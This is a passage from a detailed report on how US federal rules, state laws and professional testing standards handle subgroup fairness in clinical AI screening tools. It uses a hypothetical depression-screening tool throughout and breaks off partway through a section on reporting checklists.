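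The objection is a sound defense of FDA's reviewers, but clinics cannot use results they never see. Confidentiality is also a weak reason for omitting subgroup results, since a sensitivity figure for women or for patients over 75 reveals little about how a model works. In the draft, FDA recommends that public summaries describe the demographics of the training data, the validation data and the intended patients. Until such summaries are routine, a clinic considering the example tool would have to ask the company for its subgroup tables, including the number of depressed patients behind each percentage.

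## Fairness information in certified health-record software

Until December 28, 2026, the clinic may also find subgroup results in its health-record software, because federal certification rules require the vendor to describe the predictive tools it supplies, including how fairly each one performs.

### How a voluntary program reaches most hospitals

ONC launched its certification program in 2010. Accredited laboratories test a vendor's software against the program's criteria, and a certification body authorized by ONC issues the certificate. Vendors take part voluntarily, but their customers have a financial reason to insist on certification. Hospitals without certified software receive smaller annual increases in their Medicare payments, and many physicians without it lose points in a quality program that adjusts their Medicare pay. In 2023, 78% of office-based physicians used certified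 software, according to HHS (2023), as did nearly all hospitals.

In January 2024, ONC (2024) published the HTI-1 rule, which added a new decision-support criterion at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11). Vendors can choose which criteria to certify to, but they had little choice about this one because ONC made it part of its definition of a basic record system, which hospitals need for the Medicare program. Vendors had until December 31, 2024, to comply. ONC delayed other requirements so that they could concentrate on this one, according to *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), an analysis by the health-technology association HIMSS.

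### What counts as a predictive tool

Under HTI-1, a predictive tool is technology that supports decisions using a model that learned relationships from training data. Its output may be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The example tool fits this definition because it learned from past records which words tend to accompany depression. A yearly reminder to screen every adult would not fit, because it is written from a clinical guideline and not learned from data.

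The definition applies whether or not FDA considers the software a device, and it has no exception for administrative tools. Administrative tools such as scheduling software can also treat groups unequally. In a letter to HHS, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes a model at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book their slots. Patients from poor and marginalized groups were double-booked more often than others.

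### The fairness entries

HTI-1 lists 31 source attributes for predictive tools. If a vendor supplies a tool as part of its certified software, "a limited set of identified users" must be able to read complete, current, plain-language descriptions of these attributes. The customer could give this access to a safety committee rather than to every nurse.

The vendor must always fill in 20 of the 31 entries. It may mark the other 11 as unavailable if the information does not exist:

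- four on external validation, meaning testing on data from a different source than the training and test data
- three on results: validity in outside data, fairness in outside data, and any studies of the tool's effect on patients' health
- two on local data: validity and fairness at the place where the tool is in use
- two on how often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems

Here, validity means how well the output matches the truth, and fairness means that the tool works comparably well for different groups. The entry on demographic inputs covers race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social circumstances and health-status assessments.

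The table shows poor and good versions of the main fairness entries for the example tool, assuming a health-record vendor supplies the tool. The figures were made up for this table, except for the interview results, which were used earlier.

| Source attribute | May be marked unavailable? | Poor entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic inputs | No | "None." | "The model has no separate demographic fields, but the text it reads often reveals age, sex, race and first language." |
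| Representativeness of training data | No | "Large, diverse dataset." | "40,000 adults at six suburban clinics. English was the first language of 95%, and 3% were over 75." |
| Approach to fairness and to reducing bias | No | "We are committed to fair AI." | "Before testing, we set 10 percentage points as the largest acceptable gap in sensitivity. The gap by first language was larger, so we are collecting more data and will retrain the model." |
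| Fairness in test data from the training source | No | "Accuracy was similar across groups." | "Sensitivity against recorded diagnoses was 84% (420 of 500) for native English speakers and 70% (21 of 30) for others. Records omit cases that clinicians missed." |
| Fairness in outside data | Yes | "Not available." | "Sensitivity against interviews at other clinics was 85% (68 of 80) for native speakers and 50% (10 of 20) for others. The 95% interval for the second figure is about 30% to 70%." |
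| How the developer monitors fairness | No | "Reviewed regularly." | "Each year we interview 300 patients from each language group, including patients the tool did not flag." |
| Fairness in local data | Yes | "Not available." | "Not available. This clinic has not interviewed unflagged patients, so it cannot calculate sensitivity." |

Some of the poor entries might comply with the rule. "We are committed to fair AI" probably does not, because it describes no approach. But "not available" is acceptable for outside and local results if none exist, and "accuracy was similar across groups" could be true. In the interview study, accuracy differed by only 3.5 percentage points between the two language groups, despite the large gap in sensitivity. HTI-1 does not specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap, so a vendor can choose a measure that makes its tool look fair.

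The rule also requires results only on data from the training source, which can share the training data's omissions, and leaves the more informative test on outside data optional. In the table, the gap in sensitivity is 14 points in the mandatory entry and 35 in the optional one. ONC had a practical reason to allow this, since many tools had never been tested on outside data and a strict rule would have required new studies. A buyer can still learn from an entry of "not available" that nobody has done such a test.

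The entry on demographic inputs can be falsely reassuring. California's letter describes a 2019 study in *Science*, led by Ziad Obermeyer, of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care using past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less had typically been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Race was not an input, so a list of inputs would not have revealed the problem. Results by race would have, and the entry describing what the tool's output represents might have too.

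A model that reads free text can also respond to race without a separate field for it. In a Cedars-Sinai study that California cites, two language models recommended medication for a patient with ADHD when the case description did not mention race, but not when it stated the patient's race. "None" is therefore an incomplete answer for a text-based screening tool, even if it is literally correct.

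Even so, these entries ask for more about fairness than FDA's example model card, which lists accuracy only for all patients combined.

### Tools made by another company

The duty to fill in the entries depends on who supplies the tool.

| Arrangement | What the record vendor must do |
|---|---|
| The vendor builds the tool | Fill in the entries |
| The vendor includes another company's tool in its certified product | Fill in the entries, using information from that company |
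| A clinic buys the tool elsewhere and connects it to its records | Provide fields where selected users can record, change and read the entries, but not fill them in |

The rule binds the company that made the tool only if that company is a certified vendor. The maker of the example tool sells directly to clinics, so it could decline to provide any information, and the fields would stay blank. But if it wanted a record vendor to include the tool, the vendor would need the information and would probably demand it by contract.

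Selected users can also change the vendor's entries and add new ones. A clinic that interviewed its own patients could record the results beside the vendor's figures, where they would help the next committee that reviews the tool.

### The risk-management duty

Vendors must also analyze each predictive tool they supply for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy, and take steps to reduce the risks they find. They must have policies for governing the tool, including how they acquire and use data. They must publish a summary of these practices.

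One fairness risk of the example tool is that a nurse takes the absence of a flag to mean that a patient with limited English is well. The vendor could reduce this risk by displaying a warning beside the result or by advising clinics to give all such patients a questionnaire. The rule lets the vendor choose and does not require the gap to shrink. A separate provision requires vendors to keep their source attributes, practices and public summary up to date.

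### The proposal to remove the model cards

On December 29, 2025, ONC proposed to remove what it called the AI "model card" requirements, less than a year after vendors had to comply with them. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria in its certification program and revised seven, including the one on decision support.

California's letter, which Attorney General Rob Bonta sent on February 27, 2026, quotes the agency's reasons and answers each of them.

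ONC's main reason was that hardly anyone seemed to use the information. It wrote that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use it, and that no public evidence showed "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. Bonta replied that providers had told his office they need clear information from vendors. His office began asking California hospitals in August 2022 how they deal with racial and ethnic bias in commercial algorithms. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and hospitals generally knew little about how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

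Bonta also cited a March 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. The coalition had introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems.

This is good evidence that hospitals want the information, but not that they used the cards ONC required. The hospital inquiry began more than two years before those cards were due, and in the survey, members of an organization that promotes responsible AI said what they value, not what they had read. Neither side cited data on how often anyone opened a card.

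ONC's evidence is weak too. HTI-1 did not require vendors to report how often users opened the cards, so public usage figures were unlikely to exist after less than a year. The agency also focused largely on busy clinicians, although the rule guaranteed access only to a limited set of users. According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters made a similar point, saying that the real readers are the hospital teams that buy tools and check their safety. A committee might read a card only once when deciding whether to approve a tool for 50,000 patients, and that reading could prevent a bad purchase while barely adding to a count of views.

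ONC's second reason was that it knew of no published research showing that the requirement had improved how health care organizations evaluate or use AI. Bonta answered that if the cards were hard to use, the agency should improve them. That answer seems reasonable because HTI-1 allows poor entries, but it does not show that better cards would lead to better decisions.

The third reason was uneven treatment. Certified vendors had told ONC it was "unacceptable" that technology companies selling similar tools outside the program did not have the same duties. They had a point. A record vendor supplying the example tool would have to complete the entries, but the tool's maker would not if it sold the same software directly. Bonta responded that certified products are so widespread that the standard still influences the whole industry, and that ONC should not settle for the lowest common denominator.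 That influence made the requirement useful, but not fair to the vendors. ONC could not extend the duty to the other companies, because its certification criteria apply only to products in the program.

ONC expected that a lighter burden would promote innovation. Bonta argued that transparency promotes it too, because hospitals are more willing to adopt tools they trust. There is little direct evidence for either claim. ONC also relied on executive orders. Bonta said these could not justify the change by themselves because courts still review whether an agency acted reasonably, though that argument would matter only if someone challenged the rule in court.

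### The final rule

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026, and published it two days later. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the rule removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, and still revises seven. According to Pennic, ONC kept the requirements on privacy, security, usability and quality management. But it removed the model card and risk management requirements as proposed, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the cards.

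The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software developers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but it did not mention model cards. HHS estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers all the changes, so it does not show what the cards cost.

Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. This argument is reasonable for tools that FDA reviews as devices, but less convincing for non-device decision support, because neither FDA review nor the nondiscrimination rule normally applies to the developer. For those tools, ONC has removed the only federal rule that required vendors to report fairness results.

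### What vendors must do now

As of early December 2026, a certified vendor must still keep the source attributes for its predictive tools complete and current, manage those tools' risks and publish a summary of its risk management. According to GAO, a few parts of HTI-5 take effect on January 1, 2027, but Nonalgorithmic gives December 28 as the effective date for the model card and risk management provisions.

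After a government shutdown, ONC used enforcement discretion to give vendors until March 1, 2026, to make HTI-1 updates that were due on January 1. ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* covers only failures that arise from missing the January 2026 deadline, so it does not excuse a vendor that never provided source attributes, which were due a year earlier. Before leaving any entry blank, a vendor should check ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* page.

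From December 28, the certification program will no longer require vendors to provide the cards or correct existing ones. A vendor may leave its existing cards in place, so a card could remain on screen after an update has changed the tool's performance. Clinics should check the date and software version on any card they rely on.

The maker of the example tool still has reasons to prepare the good entries. FDA recommends disclosing much of the same information for non-device decision support, and it may ask for subgroup results if the tool is a device.

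## What hospitals, clinics and state laws add

A clinic that asks the maker of the example tool for subgroup results may be trying to meet its own legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), the final rule implementing Section 1557, applies this ban to decision support tools (45 CFR 92.210).

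The rule applies to covered entities, chiefly hospitals, clinics and insurers that take federal money. HHS also used the rule to start counting Medicare Part B, which pays for doctors' visits, as federal financial assistance. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) concludes that any provider receiving Medicare payments is now covered.

| Paragraph of 92.210 | What a covered entity must do | Binding since |
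|---|---|---|
| (a) | Not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of patient care decision support tools | July 5, 2024 |
| (b) | Make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools it uses that "employ input variables or factors that measure" any of the six traits | May 1, 2025 |
| (c) | Make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool identified under (b) | May 1, 2025 |

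A patient care decision support tool is anything, automated or not, that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. A paper triage flowchart counts, and so does the example tool. Billing and scheduling tools don't count if they are unrelated to clinical decisions, so the rule is narrower on this point than the certification rule for health-record software. In 2024 HHS asked for comments on whether to extend section 92.210 to these tools.

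FDA authorization does not satisfy these duties. Some commenters told HHS that clinicians trust FDA's review, but HHS replied that using an authorized device in real clinics can introduce bias. HHS also did not adopt a suggested safe harbor for entities that use a tool as its developer intended.

### What counts as a reasonable effort

Neither (b) nor (c) requires a particular result. HHS accepted that it is not always possible to eliminate the risk of bias from a tool. Its Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which enforces the rule, judges each case on its facts. The preamble to the rule lists four factors that OCR may consider when it reviews efforts to identify tools. OCR's *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to covered entities, repeats these factors and adds another, the information available at the time.

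| Factor | How it might apply to a clinic using the example tool |
|---|---|
| Size and resources | A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer should do more than a two-doctor practice |
| Information available at the time of use | A published study of the tool's errors could put the clinic on notice |
| Use as the developer intended and regulators approved, or customized use | A clinic that changed the threshold itself would have more to explain |
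| Product information from the developer | A clinic that received the 85% and 50% sensitivity figures could not plead ignorance |
| A process for evaluating tools | The clinic could show its purchasing checklist and its record of complaints |

The letter is guidance that OCR's director signed on January 10, 2025, ten days before the administration changed. The four factors in the preamble are a firmer basis for planning because HHS published them with the rule.

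For mitigation, the letter suggests written policies, staff training, audits of real-world performance and a way for qualified staff to override the tool. Overrides would do little about the example tool's main weakness, which is that it misses depressed patients. A nurse can dismiss a false flag, but there is no flag to review when the tool misses someone. Giving every adult a short depression questionnaire, whatever the tool's output, would protect those patients better.

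The amount of mitigation also depends on the trait. HHS calls race "highly suspect" as an input, while age often has a clinical purpose. A clinic may be able to justify using age by showing that its use is clinically indicated and does not lead to discrimination.

Some commenters objected that auditing every algorithm was infeasible and that they would have to monitor their suppliers. Others wanted HHS to require specific steps, such as staff training and annual reports. HHS chose the "reasonable efforts" standard as a compromise. Under this standard, a small practice doesn't have to run its own validation study, but no clinic can be certain it has done enough to comply.

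### When the input is free text

HHS evidently wrote the identification duty with separate variables in mind. Its main example is an older kidney function equation in which the clinician enters whether the patient is Black. That entry changed the result, so Black patients had to have more advanced kidney failure to receive the same care. The example tool has no such field, but the text it processes can still reveal a patient's background.

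Under the preamble, covered entities do not have to identify every tool whose inputs measure a protected trait indirectly, because there are so many such measures. They should, however, "exercise caution" with tools known to use them. The general ban in paragraph (a) also covers proxy discrimination, where a neutral-looking variable stands in for a protected trait. On this reading, a tool that picks up only dialect or turns of phrase would fall under (a) but not (b) or (c), since (c) applies only to tools identified under (b). DLA Piper noted that the rule does not directly address implicit bias, which the firm considers a large part of the problem with AI in health care.

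However, clinical text also states some patient characteristics directly. A note that begins "68-year-old Black woman with multiple sclerosis" gives the patient's age, race, sex and a likely disability. The model receives these facts as words instead of fields, but paragraph (b) covers "factors" as well as variables and does not mention fields. HHS did not discuss this case, so the following classifications are inferences.

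| What the tool reads | Does the identification duty apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Age entered on the intake form | Yes | It is a direct measure |
| Notes that state race, sex or disability | Probably | The text states the trait, though not in a separate field |
| Messages that reveal background only through dialect or phrasing | Probably not | These are indirect measures |
| Notes from which the developer has removed stated traits | Probably not | Only indirect clues remain, but the general ban still applies |

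The example tool reads intake answers and clinicians' notes, so a clinic should assume that the duty applies. Paragraph (c) then requires efforts to mitigate "the risk of discrimination resulting from the tool's use", which is not limited to the trait that brought the tool under paragraph (b). A clinic that identified the tool because it reads ages might therefore also have to address a gap between national-origin groups. It could argue for a narrower duty, since HHS wrote that mitigation may vary with the input variable.

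Examples from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) also make the narrow reading harder to defend. A pulse oximeter has no input for race, yet OCR describes it as a tool that may require mitigation, because falsely high readings have delayed care for patients of color. OCR does not explain in the letter how an oximeter meets the wording of (b), but it could take the same view of a text-based tool with a known gap.

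First language is not one of the six traits. The rule protects patients with limited English under its ban on national-origin discrimination, but a patient whose first language is Spanish may have grown up in Texas and be fluent in English. The gap between 85% and 50% therefore suggests a possible national-origin problem, but the clinic would need results by national origin or English proficiency to find out.

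A clinic loses little by treating any free-text tool as identified. It would add the tool to a register, ask the developer for subgroup results and decide what to do about them. If a covered entity knows, or should know, that a tool could result in discrimination, HHS already expects it to consult public sources or ask the developer.

### Unequal results without intent

If only the general ban applies, it matters a great deal whether it covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. In 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department then removed disparate-impact liability from its own Title VI regulations in a December 2025 rule (Federal Register, 2025).

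HHS announced its version on July 23, 2026, effective immediately. The department argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the old provisions encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions by race to reduce their legal risk. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, had opposed the Justice Department's rule, warning that without such protections, discriminatory effects in health care would be harder to identify and remedy.

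Both concerns could arise with the example tool. A clinic worried about statistics might lower the threshold for one ethnic group. But it could also measure a gap between groups and then improve screening for everyone, and the old provisions gave it a reason to check for such gaps.

*HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), from LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, explains that the changes are limited to Title VI. They do not amend 92.210 or the separate laws on sex, age and disability discrimination. However, Section 1557 uses the enforcement mechanisms of those older laws, including Title VI for race, color and national origin. OCR therefore seems unlikely to pursue a race claim under Section 1557 based only on unequal results. The July rule does not settle whether a court would accept such a claim.

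Patients have little recourse under Title VI itself. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under that law. This left enforcement to agencies, and HHS has now given up that role.

HHS will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence of intent. A sensitivity of 50% in one group would not by itself show that a clinic meant to neglect those patients, but an email rejecting an inexpensive fix because of where the patients came from might.

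The policy change leaves the meaning of paragraph (c) uncertain. If "discrimination" now means only intentional discrimination, a clinic could argue that it has no duty to mitigate errors that nobody intended. That reading would give the paragraph little effect, and it would not fit OCR's oximeter example. But the office's current leaders could adopt it in new guidance, and a clinic cannot be sure that they will enforce the paragraph as their predecessors described it.

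The July rule also affects remedies. According to LeadingAge, HHS removed a provision that let recipients give special consideration to race, color or national origin to reach groups they had not adequately served. A clinic that offered extra depression screening only to patients of one national origin would now face a greater legal risk. Offering the screening to all adults avoids that risk, and the Section 1557 rule still requires clinics to provide interpreters.

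### Current status and enforcement

A federal court has struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but not 92.210. On October 22, 2025, a district court in Mississippi ruled in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* that HHS had exceeded its authority by defining sex discrimination to include gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on June 2, lists the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS says OCR will continue to enforce the protections for race, color, national origin, age and disability, as well as the sex discrimination protections that the court did not vacate.

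The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still included the Section 1557 rule in July 2026.

There appear to be no public enforcement cases under 92.210 as of early December 2026. OCR has acted in cases that do not concern decision-support tools. In September, HHS (2026) announced that OCR had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions at Duke's medical school. The same day, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department.

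The closest precedent comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when OCR investigated state plans for rationing hospital care, some of which gave lower priority to older or disabled patients. OCR examined each plan individually and gave the states extensive technical help, and six states revised their plans. This suggests that a first case under 92.210 might end in a negotiated change instead of a penalty.

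Complaints are an unreliable way to find biased screening. HHS called it a best practice for covered entities to tell patients which tools they use, but declined to require it. A depressed patient whom the example tool missed would probably not know that software had read her messages. HHS also promised to use compliance reviews, but the office must still choose a clinic and ask about its tools.

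### How the rule reaches developers

Most developers have no duties under 92.210 unless they are covered entities, such as a hospital that builds its own software. HHS declined to make developers strictly liable or to let clinics share liability with them. A clinic therefore remains responsible for its own use of the example tool, even if the developer caused the gap.

A clinic can pass some of the burden to vendors when it buys tools. The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests that covered entities ask vendors which inputs their tools use, and that they might prefer vendors who answer. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) concludes that the rule creates significant responsibilities for technology companies as well as covered entities. For most companies, those responsibilities are commercial and come from selling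 to covered entities.

| Question a clinic might ask | Useful answer from the example tool's developer |
|---|---|
| Does the tool use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability? | "It has no separate fields for them except age, but it reads notes that often state them." |
| Does the output change when those details change? | "We altered stated race, sex and age in 500 test notes. Here are the changes in score." |
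| How accurate is it for each group? | "Sensitivity was 85% for native English speakers and 50% for others, based on 80 and 20 depressed patients." |
| What should we do about known gaps? | "Do not treat an unflagged patient as screened. Give every adult a questionnaire." |
| Will you tell us when the results change? | "Yes. We will send new subgroup results with each update." |

The second question is based on a test that the letter suggests for tools a covered entity is not yet using. The test can show that a model reacts to the word "Black", but a tool can pass it and still miss half the depressed patients in one group. The third question is therefore the most important, although the rule does not require a clinic to ask it. HHS says only that covered entities do not have to obtain a developer's datasets or other attribute information.

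These questions will matter more after December 28, 2026, when the source-attribute requirement ends. HHS designed 92.210 to work "in tandem" with that requirement, so that a hospital could look up whether a tool used race or age. Hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts, but they will have lost one of the easiest ways to meet that duty.

### How many hospitals test for bias

The best-known national figures come from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, conducted before the identification and mitigation duties took effect. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had used data from their own health system to evaluate models for accuracy, and 44% had used it to evaluate them for bias. The 44% amounts to roughly 29%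 of all the hospitals.

The hospitals reported their own practices, and readers can infer little from a "yes" about the quality of the evaluation. A hospital could answer "yes" after comparing how often a tool flagged men and women, even if it never checked whom the tool had missed. The survey also did not cover independent primary care clinics, which are the example tool's main customers and probably have fewer analysts than hospitals.

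Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate models locally. Because OCR's first factor is size and resources, poorer hospitals also have a lighter legal duty. This is fair to the hospitals, but their patients may get the least protection from a biased tool unless the developer does the testing. In June, Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health organizations had asked HHS for support in governing AI and evaluating tools.

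### State laws

State laws on AI in health care mostly address disclosure, human review or insurance decisions, and few require anyone to measure how well a tool performs for different subgroups. Three laws that have taken effect illustrate the range.

| Law | In effect since | Whom it binds | Relevance to the example tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | Health plans and insurers that use AI to review whether care is medically necessary | The AI may not discriminate, directly or indirectly, in violation of the law. This does not cover screening in a clinic |
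| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Licensed therapists and companies that offer therapy | Therapists may not let AI detect emotions or mental states. The law has no test for bias |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | January 1, 2026 | Developers and users of AI in Texas | Bans AI developed or used with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove intent |

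The Illinois law could matter most to sales. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so a primary care doctor could probably still use the tool, but a psychologist at the same clinic might not be able to, even if the tool were equally accurate across patient groups. The Texas law binds developers directly, which 92.210 usually does not, but a company would be unlikely to violate it just by failing to test its tool on some groups.

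Colorado's 2024 AI act was much broader. As passed, it required developers and users of high-risk AI, including some systems used in health care, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, while debate over its content continued. Developers selling in Colorado should therefore check the act's current text and start date.

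The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and criticized Colorado's act by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a developer should treat each state's law as binding unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

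## What professional standards ask for

Federal and state rules leave most details of a subgroup study to the developer. Professional standards cover some of these details, such as how to choose the groups, what to disclose about the interviewers and how to report a result based on only 20 patients. Few of these standards bind a software company directly. They apply when a psychologist's ethics code, a journal, an accrediting body or a customer's contract requires someone to follow them.

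### Standards for psychological tests

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the main American reference on testing. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) have published it jointly since 1966. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the 2014 edition replaced one from 1999 and has been free to read since March 2021.

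The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* has chapters on validity, reliability and fairness. It considers a test fair if scores mean the same thing for everyone in the intended population. Developers should keep irrelevant traits, such as skill in English on a measure of mood, from affecting the score. If credible evidence suggests that scores mean different things in different groups, developers or users should investigate. A publisher who claims that a test suits a particular group should supply evidence for the claim.

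Fairness in this sense requires that equally depressed people get similar scores, whatever their group. It does not require equal average scores, because a group in which depression is twice as common should score higher on average. When people with the same severity of a condition score differently on a question because of their group, testing specialists call this differential item functioning.

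This approach can help explain the example tool's gap. Suppose the tool flags 90% of patients with severe depression and 40% of those with mild depression, whatever their first language. If 90% of the depressed native English speakers in the study had severe depression, compared with 20% of the depressed non-native speakers, sensitivity would be 85% for native speakers and 50% for non-native speakers. Equally ill patients would be equally likely to be flagged, and the developer should work on detecting mild depression in everyone. But if severity was similar in both groups, the developer should look for a problem with language. Comparing accuracy by severity and by language separately might not distinguish these explanations, so the developer needs to compare patients of similar severity across the language groups.

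The Standards are not law, although the Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* notes that they have influenced federal and state laws on school testing. In health care, they matter most to psychologists. The version of the American Psychological Association's ethics code that took effect in 2017 binds the association's members, and some state licensing boards apply it to other psychologists. Under the code, psychologists should use assessment instruments shown to be valid and reliable for the population they are testing, or else explain the limits of the results. They should also choose methods that suit the patient's language, and they remain responsible for interpreting the results when software does the scoring.

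The tool's sensitivity is 50% among patients whose first language is not English, so a psychologist who treated the lack of a flag as evidence that a Spanish-speaking patient was well would have trouble meeting those duties. The code does not bind the primary care doctors and nurses who are the tool's main users, or the company that sells it.

In 2025 the association also published ethical guidance on AI for psychologists who provide health services. It advises them to tell patients when they use AI, to evaluate tools for bias and to have a person make the final decision. The guidance does not amend the ethics code.

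The Standards are being revised. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues report in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards* that respondents wanted the new edition to cover AI and machine learning, address fairness throughout and apply to many types of assessment. The new edition could therefore deal more directly with software that reads ordinary writing. Developers should check whether it has been published before relying on the 2014 text.

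### Is the example tool a test?

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines a test as any device or procedure that obtains "a sample of an examinee's behavior in a specified domain" and scores it by a standardized process. This wording comes from Knowt's online study cards of the same title, which reproduce the edition's key terms.

There is a good case that the Standards cover the example tool. Writing is behavior, and the tool applies the same scoring procedure to every patient's words. It uses the score to infer a psychological condition, as a depression questionnaire does. The Standards also cover scales and inventories that have no right or wrong answers, so a developer can't avoid them by arguing that nobody passes or fails. If a company could avoid the Standards by collecting the same information without asking questions, patients would lose protection when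 they were least aware of being assessed.

The case against treating the tool as a test starts with the word "examinee". A patient who writes to ask about a prescription has not agreed to take a test and does not know that her wording will affect a score. Testing specialists normally control the conditions so that everyone answers the same questions with similar instructions, but one of the tool's patients may send 30 messages about her children while another sends none. Clinicians' notes fit the definition even less well because they are samples of the clinician's behavior. A developer could reasonably argue that the product is a clinical prediction model, like software that estimates heart risk from a medical record, and that medical standards suit it better.

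Whether the Standards apply probably depends on the input. The intake form is close to an ordinary psychological test because every patient sees the same questions. The case is debatable for messages and weak for notes. The example tool combines all three in one score, so its developer can't confidently claim that the Standards are irrelevant. For a psychologist, whether the tool counts as a test may matter less, since the ethics code covers assessment instruments and techniques generally.

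If the tool is a test, its developer needs more evidence than an accuracy study provides. The Standards describe five sources of validity evidence, and the right-hand column lists possible ways for the developer to gather evidence from each source, broken down by group.

| Source of evidence | Possible study for the example tool |
|---|---|
| Content | Ask clinicians and patients from each language group whether the words that raise the score are ones that depressed people in that group use |
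| Response processes | Ask patients how they wrote their messages, including whether a relative or a translation program helped |
| Internal structure | Check the intake questions for differential item functioning |
| Relations to other variables | Compare flags with diagnostic interviews in each group |
| Consequences of testing | Record what care flagged and unflagged patients receive in each group |

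A company that prepared only for FDA review would probably have the interview study but might have little of the rest. Studying response processes seems especially valuable for a text-based tool. If many patients with limited English ask a bilingual daughter to write for them, the tool is scoring the daughter's choice of words. Accuracy figures could show that the tool works badly for these patients, but not why.

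The Standards also call for evidence of reliability in each relevant group. To check this, the developer could score two separate months of messages from patients whose condition had not changed. If the scores were stable for patients who write long messages but erratic for those who write short ones, a patient who writes short messages might be flagged one month but not the next for no clinical reason.

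### Checklists for published studies

A developer who publishes a study of the tool faces a different set of standards, written mostly by medical researchers and statisticians. Reporting checklists specify what authors should disclose, and appraisal tools help readers judge whether a study is sound.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest reporting checklist. It covers studies that develop or evaluate a model that predicts a diagnosis or a future health outcome, and it replaces a 2015 version that barely covered fairness. A companion checklist, TRIPOD-LLM, covers studies of large language models in health care. Its developers keep revising it, so authors need to check for the current version. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) covers studies that compare an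 AI test with a reference standard.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for appraising studies, covering how researchers built and evaluated a model. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the STANDING Together recommendations for datasets, which drew on input from more than 350 people in 58 countries.

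All five are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. A company that never publishes its study can ignore them without breaking any rule.

| Document | What it is for | Item most relevant to subgroups | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting on clinical prediction models | Accuracy, "including for any key subgroups (eg, sociodemographic)" | Authors decide which subgroups are "key" |
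| TRIPOD-LLM | Reporting on language models in health care | The languages and countries of origin of the data | The item on performance does not mention subgroups |
| STARD-AI | Reporting on the accuracy of AI tests | Discussion of algorithmic bias and fairness | No acceptable difference between groups |
| PROBAST+AI | Judging the quality of a model or study | "Were outcomes defined and assessed in a similar way for all participants?" | None of the main questions asks for results by group |
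| STANDING Together | Documenting and using health datasets | "comparison of performance for each group versus aggregate performance" | Developers and auditors decide which differences to investigate |

The example tool could fall under all three reporting checklists if it uses a large language model, because it predicts a diagnosis and the developer compares its flags with interviews. TRIPOD+AI seems the best starting point. TRIPOD-LLM adds useful details about text, such as the dates of the oldest and newest material and the instructions given to the people who labeled it. But an author who followed only TRIPOD-LLM could describe the languages in the training data without reporting accuracy by language.

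#### What TRIPOD+AI adds to an accuracy table

Collins and colleagues want authors to consider group differences at every stage of a study. Reporting several of their items would reveal problems that may not show in a table of sensitivities.

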